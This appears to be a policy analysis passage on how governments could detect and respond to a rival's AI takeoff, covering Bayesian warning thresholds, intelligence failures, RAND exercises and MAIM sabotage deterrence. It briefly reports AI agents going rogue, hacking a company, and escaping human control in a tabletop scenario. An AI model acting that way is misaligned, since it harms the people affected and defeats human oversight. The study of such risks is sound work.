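Sources can overlap as well as causes. For example, two agencies may unknowingly rely on the same informant. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) give each source its own credibility in their model of warning, so doubts about a source reduce the value of every report from it. AI tools create a newer form of this problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that analysts treat the outputs of several AI models as data points to compare, but models that draw on the same reports do not provide independent evidence.

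Repeated alarms need the same care. If the first warning system raised a second alarm a month later for unrelated reasons, the probability would go from 20% to about 66%. But many causes of false alarms last for months. If a growth spurt triggered the first alarm, it would probably trigger the second too, so the second would add almost no evidence.

### How probable is probable enough

A probability does not by itself tell a government what to do. Let p be the probability of a takeoff, F the cost of responding to one that was not coming, and M the extra cost of failing to respond to a real one. A government that responds risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. A government that does nothing risks p × M. The two are equal at the action threshold, p*:

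p* = F / (F + M)

Above this threshold, responding has the lower expected cost.

Suppose a cheap precaution, such as bringing forward repairs to vulnerable government networks, costs 1 unit whether or not a takeoff is coming, and prevents 20 units of harm if one is. F is then 1, and M is 19, the harm prevented minus the cost of the precaution. The threshold is 5%, so the precaution is well worth taking if the probability of a takeoff is 10%.

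Now suppose that an attack on the rival's data centres would cause 100 units of damage through retaliation, and would prevent 150 units of harm if a takeoff was under way. F is 100, M is 50 (150 minus 100) and the threshold is 67%. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 90 units from attacking and 5 from not attacking. If a government initially put the probability at 3%, it would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 to justify the precaution, but about 65 to justify the attack.

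That calculation assumes the attack would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. If the attack had only an even chance of success, it would cause 100 units of harm and prevent an average of 75 even if a takeoff were certain, so no probability of a takeoff could justify it.

The formula can also justify a reckless attack, because M is the hardest number to estimate and leaders may set it very high. AI Frontiers argues that a state that expected relentless domination by its rival could see a miss as an existential danger, and might accept retaliation as the lesser harm. If an attack prevented 1,500 units of harm instead of 150, the threshold would fall below 7%. A single alarm from the first warning system would then be enough to trigger an attack, even though four in five of its alarms are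 false.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that nuclear-armed states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. But a leader who counts domination as an existential loss has to measure nuclear war on the same scale. If the attack itself would cause 1,500 units of damage, the leader would gain nothing by attacking, even if the takeoff were certain.

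Fear of being attacked can lower the threshold further. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and therefore wants to attack first. This can happen even if neither side has evidence of an actual takeoff.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which a government often has. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst can use each period to issue one of several alerts, each tied to a planned response, or wait for more signals. Waiting is worthwhile if the next signals are likely to change the decision and enough time remains to act on them. Each response has a minimum lead time, and a correct warning that leaves less time than that counts as a failure. For a takeoff, this favours several alerts over one. An early alert, issued at a low probability, would trigger cheap measures that take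 months, while a later alert, issued at a much higher probability, would be required for any response that could start a war.

Their approach assumes that the analyst and the leader agree on how bad each kind of error would be. An analyst who doesn't know how bad the leader thinks a miss would be can't set the threshold, and would do better to report the probability itself.

### The time budget

Suppose a response no longer helps once AI progress is ten times as fast as today. In the growth model's central case, an agency that noticed when the pace had doubled would have 7.6 months before that point. It would spend part of that time confirming that the acceleration was real, analysing what it meant and getting a decision.

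A careful process might take three months to confirm the change, since noisy benchmark scores can hide a speed-up for about that long. Analysis and the decision might take another month each, for a total of five months. An emergency process might take two months, with one month to confirm the change and two weeks for each of the other steps. The table subtracts these totals from the time available at different values of r, the returns to research effort.

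| Returns to research effort (r) | Months from doubled to tenfold pace | Left after the careful process | Left after the emergency process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 14 | 9 | 12 |
| 1.39 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 1.9 | 3.9 | none | 1.9 |
| 3.21 | 2.3 | none | 0.3 |

At an r of 3.21, even the emergency process leaves only about nine days to respond. The emergency figures are also optimistic for a foreign agency, given that METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic with the company's cooperation. The available time is counted from when the pace doubles, so any delay before the first report arrives also reduces the time left to respond.

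Agencies could save time by checking less, but they would raise more false alarms. If two extra months of checking cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the probability that an alarm was correct would rise from 20% to 71%. The checking would also use up about a quarter of the time available in the central case. That delay would make sense before an attack, but it would be wasteful before a precaution with a 5% threshold, because the initial 20% already exceeds it.

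Li and colleagues calculate how quickly even an ideal observer could tell acceleration from steady growth. Their observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the earlier rate of improvement and how sharply it would rise in a takeoff. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, with at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of missing a takeoff. The result depends heavily on the size of the improvements, assuming the same returns to research effort as in the growth model's central case. If each improvement raises software quality by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before progress becomes infinitely fast in the model. If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer needs nine, which takes 17 months and leaves only 1.7 months. By then, progress is already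 more than ten times as fast as at the start.

A real agency would do worse, because it would learn of some improvements late and miss others. Li and colleagues also warn that the 5% limit covers a single decision, so an agency that repeated the test after every improvement would need a separate way to control false alarms. After a single positive result, an observer who began with a 3% probability of acceleration would raise it to only about 37%.

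Slow responses have to start especially early. Li and colleagues calculate that, if improvements come in doublings, a response that takes a year has to begin while software quality is still expected to take at least 5.6 months to double, to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The growth model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, already below that threshold, so a government would have to begin such a response before AI systems took over the research, when the evidence for a takeoff would still be weak.

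Agencies could easily make the mistake of waiting for certainty. In his foreword to a history of Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people fail to act decisively until they are certain a crisis has come, and that by then they have usually missed their chance (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

### How analysts misread good evidence

Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of warning signs that analysts had but did not recognise. Before Japan attacked in December 1941, American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Some reports identified Pearl Harbor as a potential target, but others, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Wohlstetter called this mass of incomplete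 and conflicting information "noise", and concluded that analysts could not pick out the true signals from it. The signals look obvious now mainly because we know which target Japan chose.

Collecting more information can lead to more false alarms. Suppose an agency tracks 20 unrelated indicators of a takeoff, and each gives a false signal in 5% of quiet months. The chance that at least one does so in any quiet month is 64%, so an analyst who looks for something alarming will usually find it. In an example from AI Frontiers, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud-computing service.

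Missing information can also be a signal. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence as it approached Hawaii, and Blum and Paté-Cornell find that this silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misinterpreted. Silence is stronger evidence when it is rare at other times. Suppose a developer would stop publishing research in 60% of takeoffs but also, for commercial reasons, in 30% of periods without one. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a 3% estimate of the probability of a takeoff to only about 6%.

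Analysts also misjudge rivals by assuming that rivals think like them, an error known as mirror-imaging. American planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Their successors might assume that no Chinese company would hand its research over to AI systems it could not fully control, because they themselves would consider it foolish. In a Bayesian calculation, this assumption lowers the starting probability and can cancel out strong evidence. If analysts start at 0.3% instead of 3%, three independent clues that together multiply the odds by 120 raise the probability to 27% instead of 79%.

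Deception is harder to correct for, because the rival chooses what the analysts see. AI Frontiers predicts that states will understate their progress to avoid sabotage, perhaps with disinformation that AI systems help to design. Suppose an alarm has raised the probability of a takeoff to 20%, and a source inside the project then reports that nothing unusual is happening. If the source is honest and would report this in 80% of quiet periods but only 5% of takeoffs, the probability falls to 1.5%. But if the rival would take control of the source in half of all takeoffs and use it to reassure foreign agencies, the probability falls only to 14%. Analysts should be most suspicious of reassuring reports when a rival would have the strongest reason to supply them.

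False alarms can make people take later warnings less seriously. History News Network notes that earlier signs of an impending attack had made America less vigilant by the time of Pearl Harbor. Researchers have studied this effect most closely for tornadoes. Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, close to the 80% for the first warning system above.

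The evidence on whether false alarms make people stop responding to warnings is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter found that tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries in places where false alarms had recently been more frequent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) likewise concludes that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms. But when Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, the actual rate of false alarms where people lived did not predict whether they took shelter. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

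Lim and colleagues' result is less reassuring for intelligence agencies than for weather forecasters. Residents seem not to have known how often the warnings were wrong, but a national leader who received three false takeoff warnings in a year would probably remember all of them. Acting on a takeoff warning could also have far more serious consequences than sheltering in a basement for an hour.

### Which remedies help

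The oldest remedy is for analysts to write down, before any evidence arrives, what they would expect to see in a takeoff, how likely each sign would be without one, and which combinations would justify an alarm. AI Frontiers also calls on governments to set clear thresholds for action. Setting indicators and thresholds early makes it harder to explain away an awkward signal or overrate a striking one. People can still disagree about whether an indicator has appeared, as Anthropic found with its own threshold for faster AI progress.

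Agencies also teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2. They add up only the negative ratings and choose the explanation with the fewest points against it. American and British handbooks recommend the method. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, a 2004 American law required agencies to use structured techniques of this kind.

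The method has a serious flaw for rare events. Dhami et al. (2019) note that its results diverge from Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the calculations above, when the explanations start with very different probabilities. Here, a takeoff starts at 3% and ordinary progress at 97%. Suppose the message, the power data and the usage limits all fit a takeoff, and fit ordinary progress slightly less well. The method counts three points against ordinary progress and none against a takeoff, so it favors a takeoff, even though the probability of one is only 24% if the clues share a cause.

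Ignoring positive ratings also causes problems. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of an explanation that four pieces of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts. If analysts ignore the support, it ranks below an explanation with almost no support and only one mild contradiction.

Mandel and colleagues also tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues about him. Those who used the method were better at judging which clues were useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method. The sample was small, so the method may not reduce accuracy, but the result gives no reason to rely on it.

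Another remedy worked much better in the same experiment. Analysts' probabilities often failed to add up, so the researchers adjusted them until they did and then averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%. The adjustment matters for takeoffs because people tend to overestimate a possibility once they break it into parts. In an earlier experiment that Mandel and colleagues cite, students' forecasts of terrorism by al-Qaeda and by other groups added up to 2.4 times their forecast of terrorism overall. An agency that asked separate teams about Alibaba, DeepSeek and a secret state project could easily get a total well above its own estimate for China.

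The gain would probably be smaller for a takeoff. Analysts in the experiment had the correct starting probabilities and the reliability of every clue, and nobody has either for a takeoff. Averaging also would not remove errors that all the analysts share.

Training also seems to help. Mandel and colleagues cite a study in which analysts gave more consistent probabilities after learning to reason with trees of counts, much like the 1,000 months in the first example. Such training is cheap, and it addresses the mistake of thinking that if an alarm catches 80% of takeoffs, there is an 80% chance of a takeoff when it sounds.

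Agencies can reduce alarm fatigue by being open about their uncertainty. The UCL Warning Research Centre finds that openness can strengthen trust in a warning and its source. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a similar result from LeClerc and Joslyn. If an agency warns of a 20% chance of a takeoff and none follows, the warning was not a false alarm, because it also implied an 80% chance of no takeoff. Leaders could judge the agency on whether takeoffs followed about a fifth of such warnings, but takeoffs are so rare that this would take a long time.

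## Who would give the warning and whether leaders would act on it

An agency that puts the chance of a takeoff at 20% still has to get that estimate to someone who can act on it. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* (2021) makes the director responsible for providing intelligence to the president and the heads of departments and agencies. That duty is broad enough to cover a foreign takeoff, but no public mandate appears to mention one specifically. The U.S. government once had a senior official who worked only on warning, the national intelligence officer for warning. Director James Clapper abolished the post in 2011.

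The current director, Jay Clayton, also chairs President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), so Clayton could warn them directly. But the task force has worked mainly on risks from AI at home. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On December 3, its members and six companies agreed on dates for setting up safety teams, external audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

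Clayton's two jobs could also conflict. Trump wants the task force to keep America the world leader in AI, while the director of national intelligence has to tell the president honestly how far China has got. Anyone who held both posts might be tempted to exaggerate Chinese progress to win support for American AI, or to play it down to show that the policy was working.

Two other bodies mainly test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates American and Chinese systems, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. Both can assess a model's abilities once they have access, but neither runs spies or intercepts messages. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee has a general duty to give early warning of foreign threats, which could include a takeoff.

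Less is known about China. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country should build systems to monitor AI technology, warn of its risks and respond to emergencies. Beijing has not said publicly who would warn him of an American takeoff. The Ministry of State Security is the obvious candidate, but its minister's public warnings about American models have focused on hacking.

Congress has considered requiring American developers to report on their internal models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would make developers report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of using models internally, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. IFP supports both bills' reporting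 provisions. Officials would learn little about Chinese laboratories from these reports, but seeing what automated research looked like in American companies would help them know what to look for abroad.

### One organisation for Chinese technology

IFP's August 2026 report also proposes reorganising the agencies that collect evidence on Chinese AI. The CIA runs human sources, the NSA intercepts communications and the FBI hunts foreign spies. IFP would create a joint organisation for Chinese technology, where staff from these agencies would share offices, leadership and computer systems. They would target regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers and chip companies, as well as the laboratories' networks and the IT companies that serve them.

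Analysts of Chinese technology, including those who work in military intelligence or on satellite images, would also get access to all the raw human and signals intelligence from these targets. IFP wants them to use it to warn when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk, and to look for smuggled chips and broken commitments on managing risk.

Shared access would help analysts use weak clues. Suppose a CIA source says that a laboratory expects to finish a new model in March, and an NSA intercept shows that its managers plan to move computing power away from customers in April. Each report has an ordinary explanation, but an analyst who saw both would have reason to watch both months closely. Access to the raw reports would also make it easier to notice when two agencies are relying on the same informant.

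The main danger is that wider access makes sources easier to expose. American agencies shared more with each other after the September 11 attacks, and in 2010 the Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a shared network. An agency might need years to replace a source in a Chinese laboratory. A single organisation could also settle on one view and lose some of the benefit of having several agencies judge the same evidence. IFP does not discuss either risk in its recommendation, though it wants American AI companies to be better protected against foreign spies.

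The organisation would also need help from people who know what a takeoff looks like from the inside. IFP would place many of them at CAISI, for which it recommends funding of at least $84 million a year, a staff of 184 and employees working inside the leading companies. It would also give CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. Unless the organisation and CAISI worked closely together, analysts might not understand the evidence they had from China, and CAISI's experts might never see it. IFP's recommendation to hire private AI specialists to help intelligence analysts would partly address this problem.

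IFP wants the White House to order these changes through a classified memorandum, so outsiders might not learn whether the government had adopted the plan.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) proposes a broader option, a hub for AI risk modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The idea followed a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol, where several speakers described the government's efforts as fragmented and aimed at today's systems. The hub would combine intelligence with policy analysis and operational planning, so officials could prepare a response while analysts were still checking the evidence. In the five-month process described earlier, that might save several weeks.

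A faster warning matters less if the country can withstand a surprise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) prioritizes resilience over winning or slowing the AI race.

### Accurate warnings that people doubted

Better organisation helps only if leaders believe the warning and act on it. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that, in the best-known intelligence failures, the most important mistakes came most often from decision-makers, occasionally from analysts, and seldom from the people who collected the information.

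Betts pointed out that evidence before a surprise is usually ambiguous, so leaders tend to interpret it according to what they already believe. They also have little time to reconsider. Betts doubted that reforms could solve the problem, because fixing one kind of error often makes another worse. For example, a change that helps agencies miss fewer threats may also cause more false alarms.

Leaders can also believe a warning and still respond too late. Early on October 6, 1973, Israel's leaders learned from a well-placed source that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large mobilisation but rejected an air strike, partly because she feared losing American support if Israel fired first. The attack began that afternoon, long before most reservists could reach the front. Israel had gone on alert that spring for an attack that did not come, which made its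 leaders less willing to mobilise again.

The warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came much earlier. In early November 2021, President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to tell Russian leaders that the United States knew what they were planning. American officials shared intelligence with their allies and published some of it. On February 18, 2022, Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russian forces attacked six days later. American agencies had given more than three months of strategic warning and several days of tactical warning.

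Many of the people who most needed the warning doubted it. In late January, Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, later said that French intelligence had thought an invasion would be too costly for Russia, which had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Some allies were also wary because of American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

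The case only partly supports Betts. France's intelligence service got the answer wrong, so the mistake occurred before political leaders had a warning to act on. In Washington, leaders believed their agencies and used the time to prepare sanctions and send weapons, though they did not stop the invasion. But the American agencies were wrong about what would follow, since many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Leaders can't assume that an agency that correctly predicts an event will also be right about its consequences.

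A warning of an AI takeoff would be harder to believe than the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. Commercial satellites had photographed Russian troops and tanks near the border, so governments mostly agreed that the forces were there and disagreed about Putin's intentions. With an AI project, they might also disagree about what its models could do and whether progress would accelerate. Washington published intelligence on Ukraine to persuade doubters, but publishing a Chinese laboratory's internal test results could expose the informant or hacking operation that obtained them.

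A president's response to a warning may depend on how the agency describes the danger. CNN reports that Trump has put outpacing China ahead of public concerns about AI and has previously called fears about the technology a "hoax". He might therefore be more receptive to a report that China was about to overtake the United States than to a report that a Chinese company might lose control of its AI systems, even if both rested on the same evidence. But if he believed the first report, he might speed up American research, which would make a second takeoff more likely.

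### Rehearsing the decision

The American research organisation RAND has tried to find out how officials would respond, using a series of exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In each two-hour exercise, ten to 16 people typically play senior members of the National Security Council and advise the president on an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A moderator plays the national security adviser, and the crisis changes halfway through. By October 2025 RAND had run the exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the project.

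*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a takeoff warning. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

The players probably had better intelligence than a real agency would. The reports gave them the decision, the budget and the deadline, but they still had to judge whether the 12-month timeline was technically believable. They also had to evaluate the American company's claim, which the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate because it was asking for help.

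Players often favoured more investment and looser energy rules to speed up American AI, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to hinder China's project or accelerate America's, while those most worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

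The split depended partly on what players thought AGI would do. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players also disagreed about how much time they had because they defined AGI differently. An agency that warned only that "China is close to AGI" would leave its readers to make these judgments themselves. The agency would be more useful if it said what the system could do and how long the advantage might last.

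Uncertainty about the source of a threat can also block a decision. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* report on the Robot Insurgency scenario (2025) describes four runs in which a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was responsible. If China had launched it, players wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If AI agents had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to contain them. They could not easily do both, and they did not know which explanation was right. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

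Players could still agree on measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they thought the United States had neither the plans nor the capabilities to find compromised systems and shut them off. In March 2025, Mitre had urged senators to have plans ready for a loss of control and for a technological surprise that put China ahead (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025).

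European officials have taken part in similar exercises. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila developed three for Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

These exercises are useful for showing which questions officials will ask and which plans they will wish they had, but they are poor evidence of what a real government would do. Only 17 of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single government participant among its 12 players. RAND says the purpose is preparation and does not claim to predict what governments would do.

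The format also cannot reproduce the failure that Betts considered most common, because every exercise begins with the meeting under way and the intelligence already presented. Players cannot ignore the warning, postpone the meeting or wait a month for better evidence. They also risk nothing if they are wrong. To test whether leaders would notice a takeoff warning, RAND would have to mix it with dozens of other reports over several weeks and let the players decide which deserved a meeting.

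### How quickly Washington reacted to Mythos

The American government's response to Claude Mythos shows roughly how quickly it reacts. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and publicly described its hacking abilities, so officials could learn about them without spying. The table shows some of the steps that followed.

| Step | Date | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Army exercise with technology companies | By April 30, 2026 | Under a month |
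| AI Incident Reporting Act introduced | June | About two months |
| FRONTIER Act introduced | July | About three months |
| Companies sign a voluntary accord | Late September | Nearly six months |
| Task force adopts its charter | October 15 | Just over six months |
| Companies due to hire external auditors | December 31 | Almost nine months |
| Minimum internal standards due | January 31, 2027 | Almost ten months |
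| Task force's 120 days end | February 12, 2027 | Ten months |

The Army moved quickly. In its exercise, technology companies and officials from US Cyber Command and other parts of the Pentagon worked through a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Much of the discussion was about how newer models were speeding up the discovery of software flaws, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The Army then planned to start testing AI agents for cyber defence. It may have begun organising the exercise before Anthropic's announcement, so it could have taken longer than "under a month" to react.

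New rules took far longer. If the pace of AI progress had doubled when Anthropic announced Mythos, then in the growth model's central case it would have reached ten times the original pace by late November, before the companies had to hire auditors and more than two months before the minimum standards were due. Those standards are also voluntary, and neither bill would have taken effect as soon as Congress received it.

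The later steps were responses to more than Mythos. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July, and CNN links the task force's creation to a series of incidents in which AI agents went rogue. A government might have acted within weeks if it had considered Mythos an emergency, or done even less if no further incidents had followed. The dates show how Washington responded to several months of growing concern, so they aren't a precise measure of how fast it would react to a single warning.

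Leaders might respond faster or more slowly to a foreign takeoff. Fear of China might bring the president's advisers together within hours, but they would have less evidence than Anthropic published about Mythos, and Beijing would probably deny the takeoff. The speed of the response would also depend largely on what the advisers wanted to do. The Army could hold an exercise with the staff and authority it already had, whereas the steps that took six months or more required a new task force or agreement among several competing companies.

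## What governments can do when warning is unreliable

The US government took months to respond to Mythos, which Anthropic had announced publicly. A government that expects its warnings of a foreign takeoff to be late or wrong should prefer policies that work anyway. It could threaten to sabotage a rival's project, prepare to withstand a takeoff, require disclosure and limits from its own companies, or negotiate limits that each side can check. These policies differ greatly in how much they depend on early detection, how much harm a false alarm does and how quickly they take effect.

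### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. As AI Frontiers explains, they argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain) would probably dominate the world, and that the major powers understand this and follow each other's progress closely. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the rival's project, with anything from a cyberattack to a missile strike, and this threat would deter both sides from seeking a monopoly.

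The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which the threat of retaliation kept each superpower from attacking the other. But a nuclear power can wait to retaliate until it knows that an attack has happened. MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival's project succeeds, so a state that relies on it has to act on an estimate of how far the project has got.

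Errors in that estimate weaken the deterrent in both directions. Let G be what a state would gain from a takeoff that nobody stopped, and L what it would lose from sabotage. Let d be the chance that its rival detects a real takeoff and stops it in time, and f the chance that the rival mistakenly attacks a project that was holding back. Holding back is the better choice only if:

(d − f) × L > (1 − d) × G

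Let d be the chance that a project is sabotaged if it attempts a takeoff, and f the chance that it is sabotaged if it holds back. If d is 80% and f is 10%, sabotage deters a takeoff only if the damage is a little more than a quarter of what the project would gain. If d falls to 50%, the damage has to be 1.25 times the gain, and if f then rises to 40%, it has to be five times the gain. Once f is as high as d, no level of damage deters a takeoff, because holding back no longer lowers the risk of sabotage.

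AI Frontiers doubts that states could observe each other well enough. One reason it gives is that the MAIM proposal emphasises compute, chips and data centres, which are unreliable proxies for progress. For a fuller picture, AI Frontiers would also track talent, energy, new algorithms and model designs, and ways of learning from less data. The algorithms and designs are the hardest of these to see from outside.

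Progress might also be too fast to observe. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days, but the objection also applies to much slower takeoffs. In the growth model's central case, carefully confirming, analysing and deciding leaves 2.6 months to act, or none if r is 1.9.

Development is also spread across many organisations. At least a dozen American developers are working on frontier models, some of them at several sites, and allied countries have others, such as France's Mistral. If Beijing watched 12 developers and had a 1% chance of a false alarm about each one every month, it would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in any month. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that AI-assisted verification could eventually cope with dispersed projects, but AI Frontiers argues that the tools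 might arrive too late. It adds that Washington may have the harder task for now, because Chinese laboratories are probably much more difficult to infiltrate than Western ones.

The last objection is that spying can itself cause escalation. An agent who can report on a breakthrough can often steal it too. A government that finds an intruder in a developer's network may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to watch, to steal or to prepare for sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but botched missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation. AI Frontiers questions whether either side would accept spying on its AI projects for the sake of stability.

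Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published a broader critique in March 2025. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates it. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block an attack, so the threat would fail against the fastest projects. They expected the result to be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

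The argument about hundreds of targets applies more to an open campaign against a whole industry than to covert sabotage of one project. But attacks small enough to hide may achieve less, as Mueller observes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Covert attacks are also harder to deter, since an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation.

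Other critics focus on the lack of a clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond if anyone crosses it. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that nuclear deterrence has an obvious line, a nuclear attack. The line for superintelligence is less clear, since even its definitions differ. AI Frontiers quotes one that covers nearly every domain, while Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes a system that exceeds human abilities in all strategically important domains. A model that excelled at hacking, weapons design and AI research but was poor at law might meet only the second definition.

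*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) responds to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. On this view, MAIM mainly describes what states will do, and the useful work is in making it more stable.

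That is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM invites conflict. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives it some support from game theory. In Root's simplest model, the United States and China play once, and each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, even though both would grow fastest if they cooperated. But the model became less stable when Root added the possibility of preemptive strikes or of breakthroughs that produce "wonder weapons". Cooperation became possible only after Root included dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

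The reply is much less convincing on observability. If states are going to threaten sabotage anyway, poor intelligence is more dangerous, because they will sometimes carry out the threat by mistake. Mazarr also doubts the premise, writing that so far neither government seems to expect a sudden and decisive loss, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That assessment may be out of date, given *Qiushi*'s November 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion.

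### Riding out a takeoff

A government can make its country harder to hurt without knowing whether or when a takeoff will come. Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy on this idea. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it looks pointless, and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change.

Frelinger and Mueller explain the term "rideout" in RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026). In nuclear strategy, a country that could ride out an attack was resilient enough not to have to respond at once. In the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons. By the late 1960s each had enough protected weapons to be fairly confident that it could survive a first strike, so leaders had more time in a crisis and mistakes were less likely to be fatal. Frelinger and Mueller want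 AI rivals to make a similar transition. They compare the race to shooting unmapped rapids, where staying upright matters more than speed and the crew can see only a short way ahead.

According to Mueller's 2025 paper, protection could involve active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and networks, and spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. Few of these measures would threaten anyone, so taking them because of a false alarm would waste money but would not start a crisis. But the government has to pay before it knows whether it needs the protection, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that reduce their efficiency if they do not see the need.

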